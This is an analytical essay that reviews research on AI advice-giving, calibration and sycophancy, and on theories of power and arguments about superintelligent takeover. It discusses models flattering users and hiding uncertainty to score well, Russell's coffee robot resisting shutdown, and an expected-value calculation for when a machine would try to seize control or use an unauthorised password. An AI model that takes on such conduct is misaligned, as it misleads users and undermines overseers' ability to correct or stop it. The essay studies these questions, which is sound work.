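Nobody in the study followed the advice, either, so the ratings measure how good it looked to a reader. Kumar and colleagues cite a paper with a less encouraging result, Luettgau and colleagues' *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025).

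### Confidence and humility

A good adviser also knows how far to trust her own advice. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) studied this using predictions that could soon be checked. They asked 502 Americans, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard to predict the winners of games in the last ten weeks of the 2023–24 American football season, and to estimate how many of their predictions would be right. Both chatbots are now several generations out of date.

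On average, people expected to get 58.7% of games right and got 60.6%. These averages are close because large overestimates by some people cancelled out large underestimates by others, so they do not show how well individuals judged their own accuracy. Cash and colleagues therefore averaged the size of each forecaster's gap between expected and actual accuracy, ignoring its direction. The average gap was 15.7 percentage points for people, 9.4 for ChatGPT and 11.2 for Bard. Only ChatGPT's advantage over people was statistically significant, although it rested on just nine weeks of predictions.

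ChatGPT seems to have won much as Meehl's formulas did, by being consistent. Its estimates varied little from week to week, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 17 for people's estimates. A person who always answered "60%" would have had an average error of only about 10 points. Giving a steady, sensible number is useful, but it requires hardly any awareness of what one doesn't know.

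Newer models did badly on a more demanding test. In an October 2026 preprint, *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues studied agents whose sources conflict. For example, an agent may recall from its training that a figure is 78.4%, then find a web page that gives it as 71.2%. A humble agent would notice the conflict, try to resolve it, and tell the user if any doubt remained. The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, two sizes of Qwen3.5 and a small Nemotron model, each running in software that let it use tools such as web search.

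Some agents were good at noticing conflicts but often failed to mention them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% for recognising conflicts on one set of difficult web searches, yet its wrong answers often expressed no doubt. On a set of research questions, GPT-5 admitted uncertainty in only 1.6% of its wrong answers. Across all combinations of agent and task, the estimated rate of such admissions fell from about 38% where accuracy was low to under 10% where it was high. Sun and colleagues suggest that training and scoring may be responsible, since agents can earn points by guessing confidently but not by saying "I don't know".

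GPT-5 then received a short additional instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name any unresolved conflict. On the same research questions, its rate of admission rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, so it could express doubt when asked, but its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%.

The higher rate is less impressive than it looks, because the measure covers only wrong answers. An agent that ended every reply with "this may be mistaken" would score 100%. A better measure would also count the right answers that an agent needlessly doubted. Sun and colleagues did not test any people, so their results don't show whether a human researcher would have admitted more.

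### Flattery and wording

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested eleven models, most of them from 2024 or 2025, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received flattering replies became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who received less flattering ones. The experiments measured only intentions, and some participants may have apologised later anyway. But the effect fits the work on Solomon's paradox, since people reason better about a quarrel when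 they step back from their own side of it, and flattery discourages them from doing so.

The participants also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again. Ratings like these can therefore reward flattery, both when developers use them to train models and when tests rely on them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too eager to please. Kumar and colleagues asked about flattery separately, but raters who have been charmed by it may not notice it.

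Models also fail in ways unrelated to pleasing anyone. Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave moral dilemmas to 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all models from 2023 or 2024. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting would help more people. They also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A model with this tendency may say no when asked whether a nurse should report her hospital for malpractice, and also when asked whether she should keep quiet. The nurse would then get advice that depended on how she phrased her question.

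People did not show this tendency to say "no". The models showed it again when the researchers reworded the dilemmas and tried them with 474 more participants, and when they used everyday quarrels from a Reddit forum. At least one model, GPT-4o, did not show the tendency, according to an earlier version of the work by Cheung and colleagues.

The most likely cause is the way developers turn a model into a chatbot. In a final study, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version that had only learned to predict text did not show the two biases, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both. The biases are a serious fault in a product that gives moral advice, but they are poor evidence that machines are inherently unable to judge, because the other two versions did not have them.

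Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could shift models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about how far models agree with people on moral questions do not hold up. This applies to favourable and unfavourable findings alike, since a model that agrees with people under one set of labels may disagree under another.

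A weighted sum would have passed these tests easily because it treats the same case the same way every time, which is largely why formulas beat clinicians. A chatbot can consider details that a formula leaves out, such as a broken leg, but it has lost some of that consistency. Clinicians are inconsistent too, but they would seldom change their minds about a patient because someone had relabelled the file.

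### What a good score measures

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that correctly judges a newspaper reliable is mostly like a person who has heard that it is respectable, rather than one who has checked its stories. They asked six models to sort 2,286 news sites into reliable and unreliable, and compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess sites against set criteria. The models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, were DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2.

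The models caught between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites, though two of them also rejected about a third of the reliable ones. Loru and colleagues then gave the models only the web address. On a combined measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, Gemini's score fell only from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. The models could therefore do most of what looked like assessing a page without reading it.

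Loru and colleagues call the danger "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible answers replace checking. But relying on a newspaper's reputation can be reasonable, and an experienced journalist could also sort many sites by name. Their better evidence is that the models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues think this may be because extreme language and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so the models rate a sound conservative paper lower for sharing some vocabulary with unreliable ones. A reader who checked the stories would be less likely to make that mistake.

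Loru and colleagues had 50 non-expert volunteers follow the same procedure as agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each volunteer and agent chose and ranked criteria, looked at a news site's homepage and up to two articles, and judged whether the site was reliable. On the 27 Italian sites that both groups could assess, the agents identified every unreliable site but also rejected many reliable ones. The volunteers' verdicts were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's.

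The form of a test can also hide much of the difficulty. In a multiple-choice question about a crying colleague, the test-taker reads that the colleague is sad and desperate, then chooses from five possible responses. In an office, the hard part may be noticing that he is upset, or thinking of a response that isn't among the five.

The answers may also have been in the models' training data. Full item lists for several of the tests that Schlegel and colleagues used are available online, as are the psychological theories behind the scoring. Models could still have learned those theories even if the test items were new. Kumar and colleagues had a similar concern about their Reddit posts, so they repeated the comparison between GPT-4o and the top comments on 20 posts from November 2025, after the model's training data ended. GPT-4o again did better, although this time three of the researchers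 did the rating themselves.

Success on familiar puzzles about biased thinking is especially easy to overrate. A person who avoids a well-known trap has usually stopped to think, but a model's training data may have included the trap many times, along with its explanation. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns of word use in their training data.

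Some researchers ask models about themselves. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Llama 2, Vicuna and other models a long series of tests in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, and found a high level of rationality overall. Many of the tests have right answers or involve playing a game. Others are questionnaires that psychologists designed for people, including one on how much the respondent enjoys thinking. A person who says she enjoys hard problems may exaggerate, but she is reporting on years of her own behaviour. It is unclear what a model is reporting on when it gives the same answer, and a model trained on a great deal of text about rational people can easily describe itself as one.

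Johnson and colleagues propose a test of wisdom. They would start from the dilemmas that psychologists already use to study wise reasoning in people, and write new versions that a model could not have seen in training. These would include much more detail, because what is wise often depends on the circumstances. The model would discuss what to do next, and human raters would score its reasoning against criteria fixed beforehand. Other models could do the scoring if their scores agreed with the human ones. Some of the dilemmas would be about the model's own conduct, such as whether it should carry out an ethically doubtful request.

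This would be a clear improvement on multiple choice, and the dilemmas about the machine itself are a particularly good idea, since an agent will face such requests. The weak point is how reasoning is scored. Johnson and colleagues themselves cite evidence that models often make up explanations that do not match how they reached their answers. A rater who gives marks for considering both sides may then be marking an explanation that had no influence on the decision, so the crooked adviser would do well on this test too.

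Testers could avoid some of this by watching what a model does when it has something to gain, or when nothing indicates that it is being scored. Johnson and colleagues accept that no advance test can replace experience in the world, and conclude that people should expand the role of such systems only slowly.

### Who has judgement

People seem to have judgement to different degrees and, like King Solomon, more in some matters than in others. Experienced clinicians did worse than simple sums, and Loru's volunteers could not tell reliable news sites from unreliable ones after reading them. Many people who reason from wisdom to safety assume that humans have judgement and machines do not, which gives humans too much credit.

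Whether the half about machines is true depends on what judgement requires. Models from 2024 already did better than the average student or the most popular commenter on a forum at giving sensible written answers to short accounts of someone's problem. But several of the models in these tests plainly fell short if judgement also requires giving the same answer when only the wording changes, and admitting doubt when the evidence conflicts. Someone who says that machines have no judgement at all needs a reason that does not depend on performance, such as Smith's view that a judge must care about being right.

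There is little sign that models' judgement automatically improves with their capability. Raters liked GPT-5's advice no better than its predecessor's, and the more accurate agents in Sun's tests were less candid. Both results are limited, since one comes from a single forum and the other from a few systems. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, and developers can train models to avoid the faults they describe. The nurse's problem, for instance, looks easier to fix than a model's failure to tell her something she does not want to hear, because a model that users like less is harder to sell.

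The tests also leave the main question open because the human competitors were mostly students, paid online workers, volunteers and strangers on Reddit. An experienced family judge, or the aunt everyone in a family calls first, might do much better. To compare such people with a current model, researchers would need long cases and some way of finding out later who had been right. That is difficult with a custody ruling, because the parents may still disagree ten years later about whether the child went to the right home. Meehl had an easier task, because it is clear whether a prisoner on parole has gone back to prison.

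## What power over people is

Power over people needs to be measured separately from good judgement, because parents follow the rulings of foolish judges and can ignore a wise neighbour's advice.

### Dahl's measure

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, started from the idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He turned this into a subtraction:

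*M* = *P*(B does *x* | A does *w*) − *P*(B does *x* | A does not do *w*).

The vertical bar means "given that", and *M* stands for *Macht*, the German word for power. Suppose a manager wants an employee to come in on Saturday. If she asks, the probability that he comes is 0.6. If she says nothing, it is 0.1, because he sometimes comes in to catch up on work. Her power over him in this matter is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If she asked twenty employees like him, she could expect twelve to come, but two of them would have come anyway.

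The second term prevents people from claiming power they do not have. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but they would have without him, so *M* is zero. A music service that plays people exactly the songs they were about to choose also has no power over their choice, however well it predicts it.

In another of Dahl's examples, a student, Jones, has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor leaves the chance at 1%, but a threat to fail him raises it to 99%, so *M* is 0.98. Dahl called the professor's right to fail Jones the *base* of his power and the threat the *means*. The base has no effect until somebody uses it. Power also requires some connection between the two parties. A program capable of forging any signature has no power over anyone while it runs on a computer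 connected to nothing. Intelligence is a further step away from power, since it may help someone acquire capabilities or choose good means.

Dahl also warned that the person giving the orders may not be the one with the power. For example, a company's president might announce policies that everyone follows, but the head of sales suggested every one of them first. Similarly, an official who always signs what a program recommends may not be the one with the power.

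There is no single scale of power, though. Dahl could get ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He thought nobody could say who had more power, because any way of combining the number of people, the kind of conduct and the change in probability would be arbitrary. Premise B2, that more intelligence gives more control over people, is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which people and what conduct.

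Dahl used "power" and "control" interchangeably, but control requires more than a high *M* on one occasion and less than perfect obedience. A prisoner who has a 99% chance of keeping the rules on any day, independently of other days, has less than a 3% chance of keeping them for a whole year. The prison still controls him if its governor can choose the rules within some range, the prisoner mostly keeps whichever rules the governor chooses, and the guards notice when he breaks them and can stop him.

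### Agendas and wants

In his later study of New Haven, Dahl looked at who got their way when the city made important decisions. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that some people use their power to keep a question from coming up for decision. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes counted winning decisions and setting the agenda as two dimensions of power and added a third, shaping what people want so that they have no grievance to raise.

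Lukes took an example of the second kind from Matthew Crenson's research on air pollution. East Chicago and Gary are neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted pollution controls in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to U.S. Steel, which dominated Gary and hardly had to say anything, because local politicians could guess how it would react. Someone who counted the company's victories in public disputes would have missed most of its influence.

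The third dimension is harder to establish, because outside influences shape everybody's wants. Lukes appealed to people's real interests, but this lets an observer overrule what people say about themselves. Dahl's subtraction offers a more modest test, comparing what people want with what they would have wanted if the other party had not acted. Nobody can observe the latter for someone who has lived under one regime since birth, but researchers can estimate it for a short conversation. Cheng and colleagues did this when they found that flattering chatbots left people less willing to repair a quarrel.

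That effect on what people want counts as power on Dahl's measure even if nobody intended it. But it is not control, however large the effect, because no one set a limit and kept the users within it.

### Why people obey

The psychologists John French and Bertram Raven listed five bases of power in 1959, and Raven later added a sixth. A head chef might have all of them. She can give a cook better shifts (reward) or sack him (coercion). He accepts her right to run the kitchen (legitimacy) and would like to be a chef like her (reference). He trusts her about sauces because she knows more than he does (expertise). And when she shows him a thermometer reading that proves the chicken is raw, he puts it back in the oven (information), as he would if a waiter had shown him the reading.

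Expertise and information are the bases of power closest to calculation, but expert power depends on what other people believe, so a machine that is always right has none if nobody trusts it. The chatbot ELIZA had some expert power over the people who confided in it, even though it had no knowledge.

Étienne de La Boétie, a young Frenchman, argued in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550, that all political power depends on the people under it. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands. The other eyes that spy on his subjects and the other hands that beat them belong to people who serve him. La Boétie thought the tyrant would fall if these people stopped serving him, even if they never attacked him.

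David Hume made a similar argument in his essay *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). The governed always outnumber their governors and have force on their side, so governors have "nothing to support them but opinion". A sultan might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards by their opinions. Hume meant opinions about right, such as the belief that the sultan is the lawful ruler, and about interest, such as the belief that another government would be no better.

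People may obey a ruler they do not approve of. Hume noted that a ruler can rely on what each person presumes others think. A soldier who hates the sultan may still fire on a crowd because he expects the soldier beside him to obey, and a soldier who refuses alone will probably be shot. La Boétie's remedy is therefore much harder than it sounds, since people have to stop obeying at roughly the same time, and each has to expect the others to do so. Both writers also assumed that a ruler's force consists of other people, which would no longer be true if machines could do the watching and the beating.

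### When a definition settles the question

Some definitions of intelligence make premise B2 nearly true whatever the world is like, even though it looks like a claim about the world. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and people's cooperation helps with many goals.

The two computer scientists also gave a formal version:

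Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>.

- *π* is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of what the agent observes next and how much reward it receives. The environment determines when rewards come, so it also contains the goal.
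- *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1.
- *E* is the set of all environments of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and Σ adds up the results over all of them.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup>.
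- Υ(*π*) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

Because of the weights, agents score higher if they prefer simple explanations. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score because it does well in only one fairly complex environment. Nobody can calculate *K* exactly in general, so a real agent's score can only be an approximation.

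In some of these environments the reward depends on other people, and scoring highly includes getting them to do things. To that extent, the formula counts power over people as part of intelligence. But it counts less of it than the informal definition suggests, because it puts every agent in the same environments and measures the reward each could expect, not how well each actually did in the position it happened to occupy. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which saying "yes" has always won $10, but the player does not know that saying it in the thirteenth round will get him shot. "Yes" is still the intelligent answer, and an unintelligent player who says "no" survives by luck. A king may likewise have power because of the luck of his birth.

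How much power over people a high score implies also depends on the weights given to environments. An environment containing a human society would probably take a very long program to describe. If it took 1,000 bits, its weight would be less than one part in 10<sup>300</sup> of the maximum, so an agent could deal very badly with people and lose almost none of its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to simplicity that motivates these weights. Someone who agreed could choose weights that favour social environments. A high score would then imply more power over people, even though the machines had not changed.

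The worst confusion comes from using two definitions of intelligence in one argument. The evidence for B1, that more computational power gives more intelligence, consists largely of scores on mathematics problems and puzzles. B2, that more intelligence gives more control over people, is easiest to defend when intelligence means success in reaching goals. Anyone who combines the two concludes that computational power brings control without showing that a machine good at mathematics can get people to obey it. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, an essay prompted by podcast discussions of superintelligence, makes much the same complaint and asks for an account of what the machine can accomplish and how this becomes power over people who may oppose it. Its title refers to the common comparison between people facing such a machine and animals facing people.

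A definition can also rule out cases of power. Dahl limited his to relations among people, so taken literally it implies that no machine could ever have power over anyone. That is no reassurance, because what he measures, the difference A makes to what B does, can be measured just as well when A is a machine.

### Stalin and the physicists

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives on his podcast, once told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) conceded that he had defined intelligence as power, and wrote that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

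Patel then considered a narrower definition of intelligence as skill with abstract concepts and shapes. The most powerful people are not the most skilled at this. He suspected that this skill correlates with extreme power even less than height does, and observed that physicists do not run the world. Developers are making AI systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and he saw no strong connection between such ability and power. He did not deny that a machine could seek power, or that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives a successful politician has.

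He thought games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. Outside games, power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to work together. An American president is powerful because the government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people regard it as legitimate. This modern version of Hume's argument is the strongest part of the essay.

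The physicists are weaker evidence because many of them do not want to run anything, so their absence from high office is little evidence of whether they could get there. Intelligence could also be important for gaining power even if the correlation is weak among the very powerful, just as height helps enormously in becoming a professional basketball player even if it does not predict which player scores most.

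Patel's last step was to move from individuals to groups. Citing the economist Garett Jones, he wrote that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well it does, because intelligent people benefit those around them. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel concluded that automated firms would probably outcompete everyone else through ordinary business, and that this was a better picture than one AI outthinking everybody. The national correlation needs careful interpretation, since richer countries have better schools and nutrition, which also raise test scores. But Trevithick's case illustrates how a society can gain power from inventions that don't make their inventor powerful.

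A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, which republished Patel's essay, used this step of his argument against him. The reader argued that thousands of near-identical copies of a model with shared goals would resemble a society more than an individual, and that each might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. This is a good reply to anyone who takes comfort from Trevithick's poverty, but it assumes that the copies share goals, which may not hold if different customers have given them different instructions. It also explains how the copies would cooperate with each other, but is less clear on why people would obey them without the kind of support that Britain's engineers had from a navy, courts that enforced patents, and banks that would lend.

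But automated firms might not need much obedience. *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture given at Harvard by an OpenAI employee, describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, competition gives its owners a strong reason to let the AI systems run it. If this happened across the economy, people could lose economic power and then political power without being outwitted. The owners would be handing over authority they already have, so this route is compatible with what Patel wrote about where power comes from.

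Patel became more worried over the year. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes him telling the economist Tyler Cowen in October that AI systems might soon "vastly outmatch humanity" in population, intelligence and speed. If they were still as willing to falsify evidence and attack institutions, he found a takeover "very plausible". In November, Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI systems would be as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, which he had not believed a few months earlier. This new forecast of what machines would be able to do is not a retraction of his claim about authority, and the danger he described to Cowen depends on the number of AI systems as well as their intelligence.

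### What control requires

A tax office needs six things to keep people paying: information about their wages, predictions of who will cheat, influence (such as reminder letters that work), force against those who refuse, authority, and resources such as money, buildings and staff. Others who control people need the same six in different proportions. More of one can partly make up for less of another, so a government that people accept as legitimate needs fewer police.

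| Requirement | Does computation supply it directly? |
|---|---|
| Information | Partly. Computers store, match and search records, but someone or something has to collect them. |
| Prediction | Yes, as far as the data and the people allow. |
| Influence | Partly. A machine can compose messages and choose whom to send them to, but it needs an audience, and promised rewards need resources. |
| Force | No. Computation can direct weapons, guards or locks, but cannot replace them. |
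| Authority | No. It exists only if other people accept a right to command. |
| Resources | No. Computers are themselves a resource, but they need electricity, repairs and somewhere to stand. |

Computation may still help in getting the things marked "no" in the table. A machine that writes good software could earn money, and money can pay for guards or for a campaign that makes a government look legitimate. But each exchange needs someone else to take part. A customer has to buy the software, a bank has to hold the money, and the guards have to turn up for work.

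## Does superior intelligence bring control?

Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet people decide how much forest the gorillas have left. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asks whether people could end up in the same position relative to more intelligent machines. He calls this the gorilla problem. Bostrom had already made the comparison in his 2014 book. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about such machines for more than twenty years, reasons similarly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares. The three differ on details, but their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

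- G1. People dominate other animals because people are more intelligent.
- G2. The advantage of intelligence continues above the human level.
- G3. A superintelligence would have reason to seek control.
- G4. Nothing else would stop it.
- G5. So a superintelligence would probably take control from people.

The best-known defence of premise B2, that more intelligence gives more control over people, is that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent. But this dominance takes very different forms. A rancher fully controls his cattle, deciding where they go and which of them breed. People can shoot a wild gorilla or cut down its forest, but a gorilla that nobody disturbs does as it pleases. People are vastly more intelligent than rats, yet most cities that have tried to get rid of rats have failed.

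The comparison is therefore better evidence that a superintelligence could harm people than that it could govern them. Yudkowsky mainly fears harm. He expects the machine to kill everyone, which would leave nobody for it to control.

### Toddlers and apes

People may dominate other animals because they cooperate and learn from one another, rather than because of their individual intelligence. Each generation starts with what earlier ones discovered. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), with 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans.

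All of them took the same tests, which *The lemur baseline*, a later study of lemurs, describes in detail. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden object or telling which of two amounts was larger. Six were social, such as following a pointing finger. In one social task, an experimenter showed how to get food out of a tube. The children copied the demonstration, but the apes bit the tube and tried to break it, according to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007), a news report on the experiment.

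On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both succeeded in about 68% of trials and the orangutans in about 59%. On the social tasks, the children succeeded in about 74% and each species of ape in about a third. If people were just generally more intelligent, the children should have done better on both. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that people have a specialised set of social skills, which appear early and let them take part in a culture.

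The experiment's demonstrators were human, which probably made the social tasks harder for apes. The tests may also be too coarse to detect important differences in intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Human adults are also far better than any chimpanzee at physical reasoning. Culture or much longer brain development may explain this, and tests on toddlers can't separate the two.

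In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues for the importance of culture by comparing two imagined people rather than humans and apes. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob is an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is less intelligent than Alice, but he has the discoveries made since her time, and banks and shops that let him use them.

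If Grace is right, a machine somewhat more intelligent than any one person would be unlikely to overpower a whole society. She points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann worked on it.

This weakens G1 but is less comforting than it sounds, because Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. Many copies of a model might also resemble a society more than an individual, as Patel's critic argued.

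### Brains and tools

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the debate should centre on power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People's brains have changed little since the Stone Age, but tools such as engines, vaccines and computers have made people far more powerful. AI is another such tool, so it can also increase their power. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI.

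They also distinguish a system's capability from its power. In a podcast interview quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan says that power depends on both the system and the environment in which people deploy it, and "that environment is something that we control". Like the software that detects false tax returns, a model cannot use a capability until somebody gives it access. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a system cannot remove such limits by improving its own design.

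A bulldozer gives its driver power in their sense, but not necessarily power over anyone. Their point about access still applies at least as well to control over people, because that depends even more on what others permit.

A blogger writing as oliviahelens replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) by asking how people developed technology if not by being intelligent. Intelligence was necessary but far from sufficient, since people had roughly their present brains for tens of thousands of years before they built an engine. She accepts that power in general also takes more than intelligence, but adds that computers will not need courage and can hire people or other AIs to supply what they lack.

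Her better objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor make their argument true by definition when they compare AI with people who have AI, because any improvement in the machine counts as an improvement in the person using it. In chess, Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to Deep Blue, argued until at least 2017 that a person with a computer could beat the strongest computer alone. She says the person had stopped adding anything by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can hardly improve on the machine in chess, but they think few important tasks depend so much on speed.

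Someone who adds nothing to a decision may still be able to reject it. A company's owner can overrule a brilliant financial adviser, human or artificial, without understanding finance, though this power means little if the owner never uses it.

Scott Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He mocks the idea that nobody can rank minds by intelligence, comparing it to the claim that no machine can be larger than a person because "large" might mean tall, wide or heavy. A jumbo jet is larger than a person on any sensible measure, and Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew. Alexander is right that minds can be ranked by intelligence, but the ranking doesn't establish how much a more intelligent being can make a less intelligent one do.

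Alexander's evidence about access is more damaging to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They expect institutions to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and cite hospitals and courts that still use simple statistical formulas. Alexander answers that individuals adopt it without waiting for their institutions. He cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. People do control the environment AI operates in, but many of them are giving it access without asking those in charge.

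Neither side has measured how steeply control rises with intelligence. Grace looked for evidence among people. An American with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than one of average intelligence, which is an advantage but hardly domination. Grace and Patel both observed that the cleverest people do not run the world.

Grace doubts the usual answer, that people are too similar for such comparisons to reveal much, because people's abilities at particular tasks vary widely. The best and worst chess players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, so the worst could expect to score about one point in 100,000 games against the best. People may differ much less in general intelligence, though.

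Grace also notices that G2 combines two claims. One is that someone who already has more control will tend to gain more, which is easy to believe. The other is that someone with more intelligence will overtake a rival who starts with more money, more allies and a legal right to give orders. This is harder to believe, but the argument needs it because machines start without those advantages.

### Reasons to want control

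Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks that people who fear a superintelligence confuse intelligence with motivation. He argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that humans have both intelligence and a desire to dominate rivals because they evolved through competition, and that engineers need not add that desire to an intelligent machine. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made much the same argument. LeCun has also pointed to orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary and show little interest in dominating others.

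They are right that intelligence doesn't include a wish to dominate. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. But G3 requires only a reason to seek control, and a machine could have one without wishing to dominate. In Russell's example, someone tells a robot to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even if it places no value on its own survival. Money, computers and influence over people are also useful for almost any goal.

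Grace's answer is that useful things can still cost too much. She wants romance in her life, and ruling the universe would presumably help, but trying to take it over would be an absurd way to look for a partner. Let *o* be how well an agent expects to achieve its goal by ordinary means, *c* how well it would do if it gained control, and *f* how well if it tried and failed. If its chance of success is *p*, and control is better for its goal than failure, trying is worthwhile only if

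*p* > (*o* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

Suppose a machine has to arrange a conference, and the result is scored from 0 to 1. It expects to score 0.95 by sending emails, 1 by taking control of everyone involved, and 0 if people catch it trying and shut it down. It should then try to seize control only if its chance of success is above 95%. If its goal were instead to make as many paperclips as possible, a factory might produce only a millionth of what it could make from the whole planet, so a chance slightly better than one in a million would make the attempt worthwhile.

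Most jobs that people give to machines are more like the conference. But the threshold falls if the machine expects its owners to replace it before it has finished, because *o* is then lower. It also falls if failure has only minor consequences. For example, a machine that tries a password it isn't supposed to use and gets an error message can go back to sending emails. G3 is therefore easier to defend for small, unauthorised gains in access than for an attempt to rule the world.

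The calculation also assumes that the machine weighs every option against a goal. Grace points out that a system might instead behave like someone doing a job, and never search for surprising ways to do it. Its goals might also cover only the near future, just as a player in a timed chess game has no reason to spend the game earning money for better coaching. Developers might be able to keep machines this way, though they have commercial reasons to build ones that find their own way to a result.

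### Friction

The claim that nothing else would stop a superintelligence is the weakest part of the argument as stated, because machines need so much that people have. Adam Elkus's essay *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) focuses on how hard it is to get people to cooperate. He describes scenarios in which a machine without a body takes over by persuading, bribing and blackmailing people over the internet. He complains that everything the machine tries in these scenarios works, and only humans run into trouble.

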